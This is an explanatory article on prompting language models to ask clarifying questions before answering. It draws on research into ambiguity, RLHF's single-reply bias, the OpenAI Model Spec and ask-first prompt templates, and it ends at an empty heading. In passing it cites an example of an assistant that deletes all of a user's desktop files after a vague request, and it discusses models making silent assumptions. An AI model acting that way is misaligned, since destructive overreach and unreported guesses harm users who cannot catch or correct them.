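# Making language models ask clarifying questions before they answer

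## What can a model do when a request leaves something out?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what people type. People leave things out when they write to a chatbot, much as they do when they write to a colleague. The model usually guesses what is missing and answers at once. Users and developers can tell it to ask a clarifying question first, which is a question about something the request left out or left open. People asked such questions in ordinary conversation and at the library desk before chatbots existed. The case for having models ask them rests on three separate claims, which people tend to treat as one.

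### Ambiguity and missing information

An ambiguous request has more than one meaning. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort such questions into six types. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the time, and the answer to "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on the place, since American and British air dates differ. "Who is Ben Stone?" fits several characters with that name (identity). The answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the version (1982, 1999 or 2014). The answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent or a single battle (scope), and the answer to a question about "the flower of the dead in Spanish" could be a translation or a cultural symbol (meaning).

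An underspecified request can have one clear meaning and still lack a fact needed to answer it. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models ask for missing facts, gives a simple example: Janet had some eggs and ate one. Nobody can work out from this how many eggs are left. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference between a missing fact and an ambiguity matters in practice. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing. The model can fill in a likely value without saying so, and every later turn of the conversation builds on it.

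Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Su and Cardie call all six of their types "ambiguity", although the year missing from the president question looks much like a missing fact. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead treats ambiguous words and names as one kind of underspecification. *LHAW* (2026), which tests models on long tasks, uses "underspecification" only for gaps that make a task unsolvable. A broader definition works better for everyday requests: a request is underspecified if it lacks information, including the user's preferences, needed to tell a good answer from a bad one for that user.

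Consider the request "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", and suppose that the heating has broken down. Any current model can write such a letter. But the tenant has left six things unsaid:

- how long the fault has lasted
- what she wants (a repair, a lower rent, the cost of an electric heater)
- whether she has given notice before
- the tone
- the country
- the length

A user who has had no heat for three weeks and whose two emails were ignored needs a different letter from one who is sending a polite first note. The user's country determines which law the letter can invoke. Tone and length are matters of taste, which research can't settle. The request is also slightly ambiguous, since "about the heating" might mean the bill, but this matters less than the other gaps.

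In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what real people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, a model that searches the literature repeatedly and then writes a report. They selected conversations in which the researcher had reworded a query after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or place, 37% lacked an exact technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. These results show what the researchers found they had to add after seeing an answer, but not how often requests in general are incomplete, because the study included only reworded queries. Three researchers are also too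 few to represent the public.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests that such omissions occur because people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. The tenant has been cold for three weeks, so it may not occur to her to tell the model.

### Four responses to the same request

Faced with the landlord letter, a model can do one of four things.

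1. It can guess silently. It writes a firm one-page letter for a tenant in England, says that the heating failed last week, and demands a repair. Each unreported guess is a silent assumption.
2. It can guess and state its assumptions. It writes the same letter and adds: "I assumed that you rent in England, that this is your first notice and that you want a repair only."
3. It can offer several versions, perhaps a friendly first notice, a firm reminder and a formal complaint that asks for a lower rent.
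4. It can ask: "How long has the heating been off, have you written before, and what do you want your landlord to do?"

A silent guess requires no effort from the tenant at first, but she then has to read the letter closely to find what the model guessed. She will notice if "last week" is wrong. She may well miss a rule from another country's tenancy law, since a tenant who knew enough to spot it would hardly have needed the help. She can still correct the letter before she sends it, but when a model acts directly on a computer, a wrong guess may do damage before the user can correct it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

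If the model states its assumptions, the tenant can read a short list and correct what is wrong instead of doing this search. The list may be incomplete, because a model can only report the guesses that it has identified as guesses.

Offering several versions gives the user more to read and compare. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that has the model list up to five interpretations of a question, each with its own answer. This works well for a question with two or three readings but poorly for the landlord letter, where six open points with only two options each make 64 possible letters. The model would have to guess which handful to write. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, add that long lists are a nuisance on small screens and in voice systems. Some users prefer a short exchange.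 Others dislike the back and forth but accept it when they cannot take in a long reply, for instance while driving.

A clarifying question delays the letter and gives the tenant more work, and she may not be able to answer it. She knows how long she has been cold, but she may not know whether the text message she sent in October counts as notice. A question is also wasted if she has already given the answer, if the model could look it up, or if the letter would be the same either way. Asking such questions is called over-asking, and a developer can limit it with a question budget, a cap on how many questions the model may ask during one task. Whether a question is worth the delay and effort depends on how much the answer is likely to improve the result.

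A model can combine these responses, for example by drafting the letter and adding a question below it. Su and Cardie's scoring allows for replies that both answer and ask, but the mostly older models they tested seldom gave them, including a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their ordinary answers.

### Why people ask each other

People usually close gaps like these quickly. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and she answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had checked it with him. They call this process grounding: speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". The amount of checking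 needed depends on the purpose, so a telephone number, where every digit matters, needs more than gossip does.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep their joint effort low, and that a speaker will often offer an imperfect sentence on purpose and count on the listener to help repair it. The tenant's bare request is reasonable by that standard, since it leaves the model to ask for whatever else it needs. In their theory, listeners also show understanding by simply carrying on with a fitting reply. A finished letter delivered at once therefore implies that the model has understood the request, which is partly why silent assumptions are misleading.

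A listener shouldn't always ask, because answering a question also takes effort. Clark and Brennan note that the effort each move takes depends on the medium. Typing is slower than speech, and people who are typing can't nod or look puzzled, so even a small check takes up a whole turn. If the tenant can soften a harsh sentence in ten seconds, a guess about tone takes less effort for everyone than a question. The problem arises when one side does all the repair work. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists the patterns that earlier research had found harmful to grounding, including a tendency to settle everything in a single turn, overlong replies, and an uneven split of effort that leaves the person to do the aligning.

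Librarians developed a professional method of asking questions before answering. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces it to an 1876 paper by Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts, who urged his colleagues to talk to their readers. The practice became known as the reference interview, a short conversation in which the librarian finds out what a person needs before looking for anything. In its classic analysis, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor drew on long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four stages of a question. A person starts with a need they cannot yet put into words, then forms a rambling idea of it, then a clear statement, and finally a version adjusted to what they think the library can provide. Taylor called this last version the compromised need,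 and it is usually the one the librarian hears. In one example from his interviews, a person who asked to confirm that a certain place existed was actually looking for information on rat repellents.

According to Taylor, the librarian tries to establish five things: the subject, the purpose, the background of the person asking, how the question fits the library's filing system, and what sort of answer would be acceptable. He thought purpose was probably the most critical, and wrote that people often cannot define what they want but can say why they need it. "Write a letter" may itself be a compromised need, shaped by what the tenant thinks a chatbot is for. If she wants a warm flat by Friday, a phone call might serve her better, but if she wants a record for a later dispute, the dates matter more than the tone. Asking what she hopes will happen could fill several of the six gaps at once.

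Taylor's evidence is what professionals said about their own work with people who walked up to a desk prepared to talk, and he acknowledged that no quantitative data existed. Still, he identified a difficulty that any model that asks questions will face. Users leave out some things they know, but they also leave out things they have not worked out or do not know are relevant, and asking directly about those may not help. This second kind of omission affects novices most. A subject novice is new to the matter of the request, like a tenant who has never made a formal complaint. A chatbot novice is new to the tool and may not know that users can tell it to ask questions.

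### Prompts, examples and simulated users

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to work from. *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) compares a prompt to a program because it can set rules for everything that follows. An ask-first prompt tells the model to ask questions before it answers. For example, the tenant might add to her request, "Before you write, ask me what you need to know." A conditional ask-first prompt also lets the model answer at once when nothing important is missing.

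A system prompt holds standing instructions for a whole conversation. The developer of an application usually writes it, and users usually do not see it. OpenAI separates its own "system" messages from the developer's and ranks both above the user's. A housing charity could therefore put an ask-first instruction into its advice chatbot once, and every tenant would get the questions without having to request them. Instructions can also forbid questions. In one of their tests, Huang and colleagues used a system prompt that cast the model as a doctor, followed by a user prompt with a description of a patient and an instruction not to ask anything.

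*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) teaches a model to recognize underspecified queries without retraining it. The prompt includes five few-shot examples, which are sample exchanges for the model to imitate. In one, "Tell me about Tesla" is labeled "true" for underspecified, with the explanation that it might concern the company, the cars or the stock. In another, a request to summarize Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 in five bullets is labeled "false".

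To test how well a model asks for clarification, researchers often replace the person with a simulated user, a second model that is given the user's intention and reveals it when asked. Berant and colleagues, for example, give the simulated user a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, along with a hidden intention, such as asking about the women's team. The simulated user passes on only the question. If the assistant asks for clarification, the simulated user replies in line with the hidden intention. The researchers then score the assistant's final answer. This method makes it easy to run many conversations. But unlike people, a simulated user of this kind always replies, always has an intention to reply from, and never gets bored, so results with simulated users are weak evidence about people.

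### Three claims for asking first

Advocates of asking clarifying questions first say this leads to fewer wrong assumptions, better results and more control for the user, but these benefits may not occur together.

A model can fill in missing information with assumptions and still answer correctly. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model medical multiple-choice cases with much of the patient's information withheld, and did not let it ask questions. It chose the correct answer 58 to 69% of the time, depending on the set of cases, compared with 86 to 91% when it had full information. The missing facts clearly mattered, but a correct answer didn't prove that the model had the information it needed. Having that information doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Huang and colleagues found that models given the same completed exchange of questions and answers could still differ in whether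 they solved the problem.

Task completion is also an incomplete measure of "better results", because a model can finish a task without producing what the user wanted. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, on instructions with parts removed or made vague. When the affected part was a constraint, a rule the result had to follow, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points compared with full instructions, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. When the goal itself was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, and the uncompleted runs included some in which the agent had paused to ask for information. A test that counted only finished tasks would therefore score runs that broke the rules as successes and runs that paused to ask as failures.

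Control is the hardest of the three to assess. White and colleagues, whose catalog includes an ask-first prompt, describe its effect as an "inversion of control" in which the model leads the conversation and asks for the information it judges relevant. A tenant who answers five questions makes five decisions about her letter, but the model chooses which five. She may gain some say over the letter while losing some over the conversation. A list of stated assumptions might have given her as much say with less typing. Simulated users can help measure wrong assumptions and, to some extent, the quality of results, but only real people can report whether being asked makes them feel more in charge.

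## Why do chat models guess when they could ask?

Su and Cardie gave ten models the same questions twice, once to answer and once to check for ambiguity. Most of the models flagged a majority of the ambiguous questions when told to look for them, but almost never asked for clarification when answering those questions. Researchers therefore tend to blame the way developers train chat models, rather than a failure to notice that a request is incomplete, but the training explanation has been only partly tested.

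### Spotting ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a collection built from questions people typed into Google. Human annotators had labeled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. They had also rewritten the ambiguous questions as 2,460 narrower ones, each with a single reading. Six of the ten models came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Chinese Qwen family.

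In the answering test, Su and Cardie asked each model to answer a question directly and scored its accuracy. In the judging test, they gave the model a definition of ambiguity and asked it to label the question ambiguous or unambiguous, with a reason. They also had another model read the replies from the answering test and record whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The table gives results in percent, and only the last column comes from tests with passages.

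| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
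| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, and none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", though "knowing" is too strong a word for several of the models. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions but also 68% of the clear ones, so its label carried almost no information. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, flagging ambiguous questions more often than clear ones by about 24 percentage points. But if GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would also have requested unneeded clarification on about half of the clear questions.

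The few clarifying questions the models asked were poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%), and so did Qwen2.5-14B.

The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but eight models asked for clarification less often and two asked at the same rate as before. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act mainly as a cue that the question has an answer. A passage about the 1982 film of *Annie* gives an actress's name but doesn't show which film the user meant. If the same effect holds in chatbots that search the web before they reply, searching could lead them to make more unstated assumptions about what users mean.

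These models would probably ask more often in an ordinary chat, because the test prompts instructed them to answer directly. The rates also come from short factual questions, where a wrong guess does little harm. When the paper appeared in May 2026, GPT-4.1 was about a year old and the other models were mostly older. An appendix table for an extra run includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025, but reports only their accuracy. The figures therefore do not show how often the chatbots of late 2026 ask.

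### Training on one reply at a time

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a conversation and rank two or more possible next replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of reply they rank highly. The usual explanation for guessing is that raters don't see what happens after that reply, so they miss the better answer that a clarifying question can lead to.

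Suppose half the people who ask a question about football mean soccer and half mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies half of them immediately, while a clarifying question could satisfy all of them after one more exchange. A rater who looks only at the next reply has to compare a complete answer with no answer, and a rater who assumes the user means soccer will see nothing wrong with the guess.

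Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, express the problem as a difference between two objectives. Let θ be the user's goal, q the query, a the model's reply and U the value of the result to the user. RLHF looks for the way of replying that maximizes the average of

U(θ, q, a),

which is the value of a single reply. A good chatbot would maximize the average of

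U(θ, q, [a, o]*, a),

where o is the user's response to a reply and [a, o]* stands for any number of earlier exchanges. Under the single-reply objective, a question earns nothing for what the model learns from it.

Herlihy and colleagues add that RLHF averages over the goals that raters imagine, rather than the goals of the chatbot's actual users. A rater who reads "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" does not know which event the user meant. Herlihy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which raters liked long, detailed replies more than users did, perhaps because a long reply covers more possibilities and the rater doesn't have to use it.

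To estimate how often the problem arises, they had a model sort 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by how much information was missing. It classed more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that a good reply would be difficult without facts the user had left out. One user wanted places to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why. Herlihy and colleagues had validated the classifier on artificial queries but not yet against human judgment, so the percentage is rough.

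GPT-4, then a leading model, answered most of these queries directly. It hedged or asked somewhat more often when more information was missing, but direct answers were still by far the most common response, even to the critically underspecified queries.

To test whether guessing led to worse recommendations, the researchers gave GPT-4 requests for films from a simulated user with up to four hidden requirements, such as an age group. They scored each recommended film by the share of requirements it met. When GPT-4 first asked up to three questions, it scored nothing in the opening turn, but its recommendations in the next turn were better than when it answered at once, especially if the request had revealed at most one requirement. The questions were also shorter than the other replies. When a request was critically underspecified, GPT-4's direct answers were the longest replies, padded with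 explanations and extra titles.

The default was easy to change. A prompt to ask first under certain conditions improved the recommendations, and so did a program that looked up the five most similar past requests and chose the type of reply that had worked best for them. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user always tolerated questions and answered truthfully. Their results show that GPT-4 asked too little for this task, but they don't establish why. No raters took part, so their role remained a conjecture.

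Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, came closer to testing whether single-reply ratings lead models to guess, though they too present the link as speculation. As a remedy, they propose that raters answer the clarifying question and read the model's next reply before judging. They tried this with simulated users, in six steps.

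1. They took search questions to which human annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted.
2. They taught three small models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) to ask, using clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written.
3. Each of these models wrote six candidate clarifying questions for every search question.
4. The researchers ranked the candidates in two ways. For the single-reply ranking, they used an existing scoring model that had learned from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. For the outcome ranking, each simulated user answered the candidate question, a model gave its final answer, and the researchers counted how many users got the answer they wanted.
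5. They trained one copy of each model on the single-reply ranking and another on the outcome ranking, raising the probability of the preferred question over the rejected one.
6. They tested the copies on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 in the role of the user.

They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the wanted answers a system gives with how many of its answers are right. Training on outcomes came out ahead for every model:

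| Model | Answers at once | Taught to ask | Plus single-reply ranking | Plus outcome ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Scores based on single replies helped Llama 2, barely changed Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3, so they were a poor guide to which questions are useful. But this comparison doesn't test the proposed cause, that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, because it ranked clarifying questions only against each other.

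In another part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models that could either answer or ask. They ranked responses by the outcome of the conversation and gave ties to the direct answer so that the models would not ask needlessly. Llama 2 went from asking about 12% of the time to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%. So rewarding the outcome of a conversation makes models ask more. But the researchers did not train matching models on single-reply rankings of answers against questions, so the experiment does not show whether such rankings make models ask less.

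The extra questions also didn't always go where they were needed. Llama 2's choice between answering and asking agreed with the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the human label is not the only standard, since a question is useless if the model can't use the reply. On a measure that also included whether the model's direct answer was correct, the trained model beat chance by a wider margin, 61.9% to 55.4%.

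The simulated users may also have been too helpful. GPT-4 had access to the wanted answer when it wrote the user's reply. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but hints could still get through. Asking improved scores even on questions with only one reading. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints from the simulated user would produce the same pattern.

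The training explanation is still the most plausible one, and Su and Cardie favor it too. But no one in these three studies asked human raters to choose between an answer and a clarifying question.

Limited ability may be part of the cause. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), Madge, Purver and Poesio found that Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions in a building task under an ordinary prompt and 303 when told to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to reason before it replies, asked 354, though all three totals include irrelevant questions. None of Su and Cardie's ten models had this reasoning training, which is another reason not to apply their rates to newer models.

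### When guessing is the better choice

Madge and colleagues also give reason to doubt that models should be expected to ask often, because people don't often ask either. They studied 100 conversations between pairs of people building with blocks in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see a target structure but could not touch the blocks. The other, the builder, had to build it from the architect's instructions. Experts had marked the places where a word such as "this" or "that" could refer to more than one thing.

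The builders almost never asked about those words. The researchers found only one case in which an ambiguous "this" or "that" was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. Yet about three quarters of the conversations contained at least one clarification question, and there were 182 in all. Builders typically asked about missing information, such as the color or direction of a row of blocks, which the architect had left out of the task.

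Most of the ambiguous wording caused no problems. When an architect said "that's perfect", it didn't matter whether "that" meant the last block or the whole tower. Builders also had an easier way to check a guess, which none of the tested models used. They placed the blocks and then asked "like that?"

Sometimes a wrong guess led to rework. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder guessed what that meant and later had to redo much of the work. Given the same point in the conversation, a model asked whether the blocks should form a mirror image. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five ambiguous references to objects in the game, where the human builders had asked about none. But the prompt required the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so this does not mean that models ask more than people by default. Madge and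 colleagues also did not measure whether the extra questions would have led to better buildings.

Guessing and then asking "Like that?" works only when the person can tell whether the guess is right. The architect was watching and could easily see a misplaced block, which was also easy to move. Similarly, the user can judge the tone of the landlord letter, but is less likely to know whether it applies the right tenancy law.

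Builders could also rely on the architect to speak up, but a tenant who receives a finished letter may not think to check it. Guessing is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake is visible, easy to fix and unlikely to spread into later work.

### What developers tell their models to do

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviors (*Introducing the Model Spec*). By February 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the new wording, a model could state its assumptions instead of asking.

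It was also only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. Developers and users can override a guideline without mentioning it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gives the example of a user who overrides the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate voice. Similarly, a tenant who writes "just give me a quick draft" has presumably overridden the guideline about asking questions.

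In the February version's discussion of risks, OpenAI (2025) gave a second reason to ask. A model may misunderstand a task and pursue the wrong goal, as in the example of the deleted desktop files. To prevent this, OpenAI told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". OpenAI kept this passage in the October 2025 version.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in the version of October 29, 2026, which relies more on the model's judgment in situations that instructions do not cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules in that version, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

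OpenAI kept the substance of its advice on asking when it revised its Model Spec. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that gets an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection. OpenAI also warns in the spec against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this puts the model's judgment in place of the person's, which is close to an objection to silent assumptions.

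OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on what a model remembers or finds in files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report on a German technology site, OpenAI wants its models to disclose an assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically, but if the bank details on a bill have changed, it stops to ask.

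Memory gives a model another way to fill gaps. If the tenant once mentioned that she lives in Leeds, the model can choose English law without asking her. OpenAI wants the model to keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred, and not to treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the user.

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 to guide the behavior of its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

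Published guidance describes a company's aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. GPT-4.1 came out almost a year after OpenAI first told its models to ask when necessary, yet it asked for clarification on about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. That is hard to call a breach, because "when necessary", "as appropriate" and "as needed" leave the model to decide how much uncertainty justifies a question. A user or developer who wants a lower threshold has to set it in a prompt.

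## How does a prompt template make a model ask first?

A prompt template is wording that a user or developer can reuse across requests. The shortest ask-first template is a single sentence, such as "Ask me what you need to know before you answer." It lets the model decide how many questions to ask, what to ask about and when to stop. Longer templates specify these in advance. Researchers have tested only a few such wordings, so the case for many of the clauses below is based on reasoning about what happens without them.

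### The Flipped Interaction pattern

White and colleagues call the ask-first prompt the Flipped Interaction pattern because the model leads the conversation instead of the user. They argue that a model can often choose the questions better than the user can, because it may have information about the task that the user initially lacks. For example, a tenant who has never made a formal complaint may not realize that the date of her first email matters, but a model trained on thousands of complaint letters can ask for it.

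The pattern has three parts:

1. a goal for the questions
2. a condition for stopping
3. optionally, how many questions to ask at a time

In their example, a user tells ChatGPT to ask questions about putting a Python program on Amazon's cloud service, and to write a script to do it once it has enough information. That prompt includes a goal and a stopping condition but not the number of questions to ask at a time. For the landlord letter, a prompt with all three parts might read: "Ask me questions so that you can write to my landlord about the heating. When you know enough, write the letter. Ask two questions at a time."

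The goal gives the model a way to judge which questions are relevant. Without a stopping condition, the questions may go on until the user types something like "stop asking questions". White and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't say how many questions to ask at a time, the format was close to random, with one question at a time in some conversations and ten in others.

They also advise users to put everything they already know into the prompt. If a fact is missing, the model may ask for it on one attempt and guess on the next. They suggest saying how many of the decisions the user wants to make, and how much the user knows about the subject so that the model can pitch its questions at the right level.

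White and colleagues collected their prompts from online posts and from their own work with ChatGPT in early 2023. They report no measurements for this pattern and warn that users may have to experiment with the phrasing to get a suitable number of questions. Their rationale applies best to people new to a subject, though these people are also the most likely to get a question they can't answer.

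### Seven clauses and what each one prevents

A fuller template for everyday use might contain seven clauses:

1. Trigger: "If my request leaves out something important, ask me before you write."
2. Limit: "Ask no more than three questions in total."
3. Relevance: "Ask only if the answer would change the result."
4. Form: "Put the questions in one message and suggest a few answers to each."
5. Stopping rule: "After I reply, write the result without asking again."
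6. Permission to skip: "I can skip any question."
7. Assumptions: "Below the result, list what you had to assume."

Without a trigger, a model usually answers by default. A loosely worded trigger also causes trouble, as Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in a test with simulated users, reported in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and had a model rewrite each one in two vaguer forms, one that hid the user's goal and one that hid the goal and most of the details. They then gave Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, a system prompt that limited it to one question at a time and included the sentence "When you think it is necessary, you may ask the user a question." The table shows how often the model replied with a question, in percent.

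| Type of request | Ordinary system prompt | With permission to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hidden | 1.6 | 38.4 |
| Goal and most details hidden | 2.0 | 47.2 |
| Complete | 1.6 | 42.8 |

One sentence in the prompt made the model ask far more often. But it asked about complete requests almost as often as about the vaguest ones, so the prompt did little to help it tell them apart. The model learned the difference after the researchers trained it on the value of different questions. It then asked a question in response to 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. Some of the questions about complete requests may have been reasonable, since a model, not the original users, had judged those requests complete. The figures also leave out replies that answered first and ended with a question, because the researchers counted those as answers.

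The phrase "when you think it is necessary" lets the model decide when to ask. A developer who knows what users will ask for can specify which missing details the model should ask about. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model when an important ambiguity should lead to a question. For the housing charity's chatbot, the instruction could be "Ask if the tenant has not said what she wants the landlord to do." Zhang, Bao and colleagues did not test an instruction this specific. An ordinary user who writes one template for everything can't list the missing details in advance, and has to rely more on the template's other clauses.

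The limit on questions keeps the model from sending the tenant a long form to fill in. A template that OpenAI (2025) published for developers allows one to three precise questions. A prompt from Google requires four to ten, and a tool by Tix and Binsted always asks three. A limit per message doesn't limit the total, so a model told to ask "one question at a time" can still ask ten in a row, which was the most that Zhang, Bao and colleagues allowed. If the total is limited to three, the model has to choose three of the six gaps in the landlord letter to ask about and guess the rest.

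The relevance clause should help the model pick what to ask, and without one it may ask too many questions. A research prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore allows only one concise question about what the user intends, and rules out repeated questions and questions about data that the model's tools could retrieve. "Only if the answer would change the result" is a stricter test in principle, but weak for writing tasks, where almost any answer changes a few words. For example, the tenant's preferred tone would change the letter, but it isn't worth a question. A better clause for her would be "Ask only if the answer would change what I am asking for or which rules apply."

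A relevant question can still be too vague to help. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added guidance to a prompt, telling models to ask about one concrete missing detail and to answer once they had it. The guidance advised against asking "Which person do you mean?" when the model could ask about the person's occupation or era. The guidance made little difference with simulated users. Qwen 3.5 Flash identified the intended meaning in 71.5% of conversations with the guidance and 71.1% without it, and Llama 4 Maverick in 77.6% and 77.5%. Both models asked slightly fewer questions with the guidance. They already averaged at least one question per conversation without it, so it could improve only which question they asked and when. The guidance also contained short examples, and the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the written rules.

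The form clause specifies whether the model asks its questions one at a time or all together, and whether they are open or multiple choice. If the model asks one at a time, it can base each question on the last reply. For example, if the tenant says the heating failed this morning, the model doesn't need to ask about compensation. Asking everything together lets the tenant answer in one reply.

Two small studies with real people are relevant to these choices, though neither involved a chatbot that writes letters. *ProCompNav* (2026) had 20 people answer questions from a robot that was looking for an object they had in mind. The median answer took 2.69 seconds for *ProCompNav*'s yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open questions, and all 20 people preferred yes or no. In a second comparison, 14 of the 20 preferred to get the questions in a batch instead of spread through the search. But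 a yes or no usually conveys less than an open answer, so quicker answers don't guarantee a shorter conversation.

In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 people answered questions to help a system work out which program they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions about a program's inputs and outputs, and in about the same time. Input-output questions are rather technical, so this result is weak evidence about how multiple choice compares with ordinary open questions.

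Set answers suit facts with a few likely values, such as whether the tenant has written before, but they work less well for finding out what she wants. If the model offers "a repair" and "a lower rent", a tenant who wants to end her lease early may not realize that she can give an answer that isn't listed. An open question gives her more room to explain her goal. A template can allow for this by telling the model to include "something else" with its suggested answers.

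A stopping rule keeps the model from asking more questions once it has enough information. In tests by Ta and colleagues, which allowed up to five rounds of questions, K2-Think V2 used about four rounds per conversation and identified the user's meaning 74% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.4 and did so 84% of the time. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show that the extra questions did harm, but they clearly weren't enough to close the gap. White and colleagues' condition, "when you have enough information", lets the model decide what is enough. The instruction "After I reply, write the result" removes that decision but also rules out a useful follow-up question.

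Letting users skip questions matters when they don't know the answer. If the model asks the tenant whether she has given formal notice, she may guess "yes" because she once sent a text message. The model will then treat her guess as a fact. This is worse than the model making its own assumption, because nothing prompts it to report the guess. If she can write "not sure", the model can word the letter to fit either case. A user with little time can also skip every question and get a draft.

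The last clause tells the model to state what it assumed. This is needed because a limit, a relevance test and permission to skip all leave some gaps open. Without the clause, the model may fill those gaps without telling the tenant. She would then have more reason to trust the letter than if the model had asked nothing, because after three careful questions it may seem to have covered everything.

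### Three templates for the landlord letter

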